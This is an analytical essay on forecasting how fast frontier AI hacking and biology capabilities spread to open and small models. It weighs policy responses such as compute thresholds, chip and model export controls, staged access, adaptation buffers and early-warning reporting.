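Suppose we want to forecast when a person with one RTX 5090 will be able to build Chrome exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so the calculation has to start with an open model of similar ability. GLM-5.3, which has 700 billion parameters, came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August 2026.

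Going from 700 billion parameters to 53 billion takes 3.7 halvings. That is 13 months (until September 2027) if each halving lasts 3.5 months, or 22 months (until June 2028) if each lasts six.

Observed lags suggest an earlier date. Epoch AI found that models that can run on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, which would put the date between October 2026 and April 2027. But that lag was measured on general tests, before the sudden jump in hacking ability. A range from early 2027 to mid-2028 covers most of both estimates. Small models would probably take longer to become able to find and exploit flaws in a whole network than to pass this one test.

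Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* makes a broader forecast for ordinary laptops. It ignores any improvement in the laptops themselves, and Pateder expects real-world performance to arrive 6 to 12 months after the benchmark scores. A similar calculation gives about the same date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, has about 3 trillion parameters and became downloadable in November 2026. A laptop with 12 gigabytes available for a model can hold about 20 billion parameters. Matching Kimi K3.1 Pro at that size would require halving the parameter count 7.2 times, which would take 25 months at the densing law's rate, until December 2028. With a six-month halving time, the date would be mid-2030.

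### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts from 2022 can now be checked against what happened. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied how nine models, including GPT-3, had spread. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers (then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would publish less about their language models, and a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best models.

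Both forecasts look right. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but not that of GPT-4, and Google offers its leading Gemini models only as a service. But the forecasts were a poor guide to availability, because other companies published their models' weights. Cottier's study did mention one such model, GLM-130B, released in 2022 by Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu. It was probably better than GPT-3, and researchers could download it with approval. Zhipu is now Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

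The lag between a frontier model and an open model that matches it has also shortened. Meta released a model as good as GPT-3 that outside researchers could download 23 months after GPT-3's publication. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's index eight months later, in April 2026. A forecast based on the GPT-3 lag would have predicted that GPT-5 would stay ahead of open models until July 2027. Epoch AI now puts the average lag at four months.

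Cottier's cost estimates fit today's rates better. The final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, a fall of 2.7-fold a year. Meta had deliberately copied an inefficient design, and Cottier estimated that using DeepMind's rule for balancing parameters and training tokens would have cut the compute by about another factor of three. With that saving, the cost would have fallen 4.6-fold a year, almost the same as the 4.5-fold in the table of rates.

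More recently, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin did not trust this result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where open models' average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

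On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. The forecast from a single index was wrong, and the average over 18 tests was closer, though it somewhat overestimated the lag. The past record was also a reason for caution. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, observed during 2026 that no open model had ever held first place outright on the broad indexes.

In April, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gave an 85% chance that open models would match Mythos Preview in science questions, software engineering and hacking by December 31. Requiring all three is sensible, because a capability that needs several skills becomes available only when models have all of them. But the calculation multiplies the three chances as if they were independent. Progress in these fields tends to come together, so the combined chance is probably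 too low. For example, three independent chances of 95% give a combined chance of 86%, but if the three always succeeded or failed together, it would be 95%.

A larger problem is that the 85% leaves out the chance that progress stops following the project's growth curves, which probably makes it too high. The project refitted the curves to many random resamples of the data and counted how often they reached parity in time, which measures only uncertainty about where the curves lie. Some of its evidence that open models were catching up faster also came from a coding benchmark that was no longer used because of contamination.

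Extending a score into the future can produce an impossible result. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that the best score for a model on a 128-gigabyte laptop rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in two years, doubling every 10.7 months. It projected a score of about 75 by May 2027, but that doubling time gives 47 × 2^(12 ÷ 10.7), or 102, on a scale that ends at 100. Linear growth would give about 66. Forecasting when a cheaper model will reach a fixed score is safer.

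### Lucky scores and missing releases

A forecast based on the best small model at each date will tend to be too early, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose developers release 20 equally good models and each score has a random error of about 3 points. On average, the highest score will be 5.6 points above the models' true level. On GPQA Diamond, where models of a given size have gained about two points a month, that would look like nearly three months of progress.

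Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring the best results. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models would exceed, then checked the estimate against models released in the next period. Except in mathematics and instruction-following, the share of new models scoring at or below the estimate was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. Forecasters could test other methods in the same way, although each of these checks looked only about three months ahead.

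A forecast for open models must also allow for the possibility that nobody publishes one. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba kept its largest Max models closed from January 2025 until August 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Even then, the downloadable version could not process images and accepted less text than the paid service. A published model may therefore lack some capabilities that people measured through the company's own service.

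Interconnects expected Chinese developers of open models to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later. These developers might also decide against releasing a particularly powerful model openly. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which a Chinese company publishes such a model, offers it first to selected companies, or restricts it to laboratories and ministries.

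The chance of a release can be part of the forecast:

- chance of availability = chance that a suitable model exists × chance that someone publishes it

If the first probability is 90% and a single developer has a 50% chance of publishing, the combined probability is 45%. With three such developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 87.5%, and the combined probability rises to 79%. Their decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, since one government could stop several companies at once.

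### If AI speeds up AI research

Ho and colleagues warn that extending a trend ignores what drives it. Progress could slow, or AI could speed it up by doing part of the research. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to whether AI can automate AI research, but partial help could still change when a capability becomes widely available.

Suppose progress runs at today's speed now, one and a half times as fast in a year, twice as fast in two years, and so on. A change that would take T years at today's speed then takes t years, where:

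- t + t² ÷ 4 = T

| Years at today's speed | Years with the acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 13.5 | 5.6 |

The most distant dates change most, so a forecast of 13 years deserves much less confidence than one of 2 years. The table probably overstates the effect on prices, because chip factories and competition between suppliers would not speed up as much as research. Faster research would also improve frontier models, so everyone else could get today's capabilities sooner and still be just as far behind the leaders.

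### Available is not the same as in use

All of these methods forecast when a capability will be available, meaning that people could use it if they tried. Adoption, the number of people who actually use it, also depends on whether people know about the capability, can make it work and have a reason to use it.

Anyone could download BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, but according to Cottier's study, only hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run it themselves. In 2022, running BLOOM for a day cost $240 in computing and produced 150 million words, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's service cost $4,000. But Cottier estimated that setting up BLOOM would take an excellent computer science graduate three months. If that work cost $25,000, running the model privately would save money only after about a billion words.

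Better software has made this much easier, so the delay between release and use is probably shorter now, though it still varies between users. A hospital may need a year to approve a new model, while someone who wants to avoid monitoring might accept a slow, awkward private model that an ordinary customer would reject.

Harm can also lag behind availability, or take a different form than people expected. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* notes that many people expected open models to become dangerous somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4 because people would use them to spread disinformation, but producing text turned out not to be the main bottleneck. With open image models, however, people can already make sexual deepfakes of others without their consent, using little more than the model and a photograph. Forecasting harm therefore also requires estimating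 what people would have to obtain or learn besides the model.

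## What can be done before a dangerous capability spreads?

Judging by forecasts like the one for Chrome exploits, governments and companies have a few months, or at best a year or two, to act. They can try to lengthen that time by limiting who trains, copies or downloads capable models, and they can use it to prepare for when those limits fail. The rates measured so far indicate roughly how much time each limit could add.

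### Rules triggered by training compute

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need oversight. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, mostly from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, so the rules can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under European Commission guidelines republished by PPC Land (2025), regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate other models as posing one. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

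Three American states set the compute threshold in their AI laws at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

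Capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Phi-4 took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a twelfth of the EU's threshold, yet it beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 45 times as much. Epoch also thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, including o4-mini, were probably below the EU's threshold.

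The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP probably misses even the leading open models. Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters per token, so by the usual rule its main training would need 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 22 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Further training would have to add an enormous amount of compute to make up the difference. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's hacking tests.

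The time before a new capability can escape a threshold is:

- years = ln(compute first needed ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with as much compute as Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table uses the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Escapes the 10²⁶ line after | Escapes the 10²⁵ line after |
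|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 17 months | 42 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 26 months |
| 16-fold | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 11 months |

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the same objection to SB 53, but assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, or grows 1.7-fold a year. Most estimates for language models put the growth much higher, so the law would need updating sooner than that critique suggests.

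A fixed line also catches more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | 10 | 61 |
| Recent trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | 80 | 528 |

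In the middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which was about a fifth the size of Grok 3's in February 2025, would be about a hundredth the size of the largest run two years later. The counts are also likely too low, because they cover only notable models and treat a model and its later versions as one. When Epoch AI made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for being notable.

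Regulators may struggle to keep up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). At that staffing level, there would be three to nine models per employee by the end of 2028. Outsiders can't do all of the checking for regulators either. Epoch AI identified 33 models above the threshold but could not tell whether another 22 belonged there, and its estimates of compute from test scores are off by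 a factor of 2.2 on average.

Raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of models it is forecast to cover in 2028 to between 45 and 148. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, developers could also train models with each new capability below the higher threshold about 15 months sooner than below the current one. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's threshold is harder to change. An early draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

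A threshold could instead move with the frontier. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. That is a manageable number to oversee, but older capabilities would fall outside oversight even sooner under a moving threshold than under a fixed one.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, while accepting that better data and methods can raise capability without more compute. This works well for new capabilities, which usually appear first in the largest training runs. It does little about older capabilities in cheap models, which are examined closely only if somebody singles them out. The EU can do that by designating a model, if it has enough staff to notice it.

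### Slowing the spread

Export controls on chips make training more expensive in the countries they target. A simple way to estimate the resulting delay is:

- years of delay = ln(increase in training cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in training cost)

| Effect of the controls | Costs fall 4.5-fold a year | Costs fall 24-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training costs twice as much | 5.5 months | 2.6 months |
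| Training costs ten times as much | 18 months | 9 months |

The last column assumes that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, the median rate for catching up, and that chips also improve. It therefore applies to a follower that can learn from the leader's model. It also assumes that the follower can still get enough chips by paying more, so a strict limit on the number of chips could cause a longer delay.

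Chip controls do much less to stop people from running a model that someone else has published. Eleven gaming cards can hold GLM-5.3, and no government can track purchases that small. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers the controls useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which she wrote, describes them as much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner told the podcast host Wiblin that there is very little agreement on the goal of the American controls beyond hurting China.

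If small developers eventually catch up, limits on chips will become less effective. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) suggests that governments may then have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well. This would be far more intrusive, since a training method can spread through a paper or an employee who changes jobs.

Countries could also agree not to train models above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors might count the chips in each data centre, have the operator keep a record of what the chips did, and rerun part of the recorded work to check that the record is accurate. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run, the operator would have kept to the agreement.

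Better algorithms make this harder, because training a forbidden model takes fewer chip-hours each year. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with only 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart think that many agreements could still be verified with strong political support, but most of the methods need years of further work. The agreement would have to be in place well before anyone develops the capability it is meant to contain.

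Limits on distillation could slow followers that depend on a stronger model. By the earlier estimates, a capability that costs $50 million to train can be trained for $1 million after 15 months by a developer catching up in the usual way, and after 21 to 31 months at the slower rates. If distillation explained that whole difference, blocking it completely would delay followers by 6 to 16 months. The actual delay would almost certainly be shorter, because suppliers have to recognise a distiller among millions of ordinary customers, and a developer who loses access can learn from an open model that is only two to eight months behind the frontier.

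China's export controls on models may become the more important ones, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. On October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models deployed overseas, but not use through a website, app or API. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

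As drafted, the rules would probably do little to slow open models. But if Chinese officials began refusing licences for new weights, people outside China would have to rely on other countries' models. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a complete Chinese halt would have added roughly three months to the general lag at that time, assuming no other developer released a better open model.

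A company can also limit access to its own model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. This lets defenders use abilities that the safeguards block in the public version, while other customers can still use the model for ordinary work.

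The lags of about four months behind Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 show how long limited access can delay attackers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on an index of several hacking tests. Without Anthropic's restrictions, attackers would have had these abilities at once, so limited access accounts for nearly the whole delay. But Anthropic can't extend the delay, because its restrictions don't bind anyone else who trains a comparable model. The delay also depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights.

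Governments could require such restrictions instead of leaving them to each company. An article in Lawfare warns that a licensing process with unknown standards could reward good relations with officials more than safety. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models, but it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the framework leaves out the models that end the delay before a capability spreads, since their suppliers cannot control access after release.

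### The case for open release

Delaying open models would also delay their benefits. Anyone with the hardware can run one without sending data to a supplier, which matters for a hospital or a law firm. Users can adapt the model to their own work and keep using it for years, because no company can change or withdraw their copy. AISI lists these advantages in its study of how quickly open models are catching up on hacking. AISI's safety researchers use open weights for experiments that a closed service would not allow.

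Open models also make suppliers of closed models compete with hosting companies that charge little more than their costs. Restricting open models would leave more power with the few companies that control the strongest models and with the governments that decide who may use them.

The argument about defence is more contested. Clem Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 after its own breach. He argued in The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can turn a model into a working defence within hours, while most hospitals have to wait for a product.

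Much of the disagreement is about what a single release adds to the risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, another one gives attackers little. The first release at a new level of ability matters most. Its developer could give defenders the model a few months before publishing it, or filter the training data, though filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking. If a competitor publishes a comparable model in the meantime, a company that waits three months may give defenders only three extra weeks.

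### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner argues that policy should focus on the time between when a capability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The essay responds to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by controlling chips, protecting model weights and adding safeguards to models. Toner agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is unprepared, but not that the only answer is to prevent access indefinitely.

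A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with the largest clusters. But to stop novices from attacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of AI ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

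The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws a similar contrast with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limiting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to such limits.

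The measured rates support the claim that controls on a fixed capability lose their effect over time, but they also suggest that the buffer is short. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. The lags measured since then are shorter, at 6 to 12 months for models on one gaming card and 4 to 7 months for hacking ability on data-centre hardware.

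A few months can still make a large difference to computer security. Suppose it takes two months to find and repair a flaw, and then half of the remaining vulnerable computers get the fix each month. If defenders have a four-month buffer before attackers get the same ability, 25% of the computers will still be exposed when it ends. With a seven-month buffer, 3% will be. Faster installation can help as much as a longer buffer. If three quarters of the remaining computers got the fix each month, only 6% would still be exposed after four months.

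Other work on computer security takes longer than the buffer lasts. Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building frontier models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. Operators that have to replace old equipment can't do it in seven months. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to invest in basic security, which is useful whichever model attackers get.

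In biology, the most promising defences block a physical step. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This doesn't become less useful when a model spreads, because the customer still needs the DNA. Take a project with six independent stages, in which AI has raised the chance of completing five of them to 90% each. The sixth is getting the DNA:

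| Chance of getting the DNA | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50%, without screening | 30% |
| 5%, with screening | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the tenfold reduction would be the same however good the model was at the other stages. The reduction would disappear if buyers could buy from a company that doesn't screen, so the protection depends on how many companies screen.

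Toner's other examples include a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring of disease. Vaccine research can take many years, so starting it only after a frontier model shows a dangerous ability would be too late. Stockpiles can grow faster if a government has already arranged funding and suppliers.

Toner does not promise that adaptation will be enough. Several dangers could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. The argument covers only misuse by people, and Toner is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

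### Early warning from frontier developers

The buffer before a capability spreads is useful only if somebody knows it has begun. The largest investors usually discover new capabilities first, so Heim and Pilz want them to test their models for dangerous abilities, report worrying results and help governments prepare. Heim and Pilz also want governments to have measures ready, including tighter control over access to compute, for abilities that are inherently hard to defend against.

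Compute thresholds work much better for gathering evidence about new capabilities than for controlling who has them. A threshold that misses smaller, cheaper models can still cover the companies where new capabilities first appear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to give lawmakers evidence before they commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state collects reports of serious incidents and checks the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

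Early warning lets preparations start before a model's release, the point from which published lags are counted. If a company told the government about an ability three months before release, a buffer of four to seven months would become seven to ten. Rules that apply only at release would lose those three months and, according to Lawfare, would also miss dangers from a company's internal use of its models. The extra time depends on the company running the right tests and reporting the results honestly, and on officials passing the warning to people who can act on it.

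Forecasting can let preparations start even earlier. Toner cites experiments in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool, it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. The later laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better on the main sequence of tasks, suggests that this warning may have been early. An early warning is less harmful than a late one if it leads to DNA screening and stockpiles, which would also help against natural outbreaks or attackers without AI.

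In the United States, these reporting duties depend mostly on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft in Congress that would override state AI laws for three years. If the cost of training a given capability falls 4.5-fold a year, it would fall about 90-fold in that time. Governments could lose early warning during those years, depending on what federal reporting rules replaced the state ones.

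Specialised biological models that need little compute could fall outside all of these arrangements. A university laboratory might be the first to discover a dangerous ability in one. The model would be far below every threshold, and the reporting rules for frontier developers would not apply to it.
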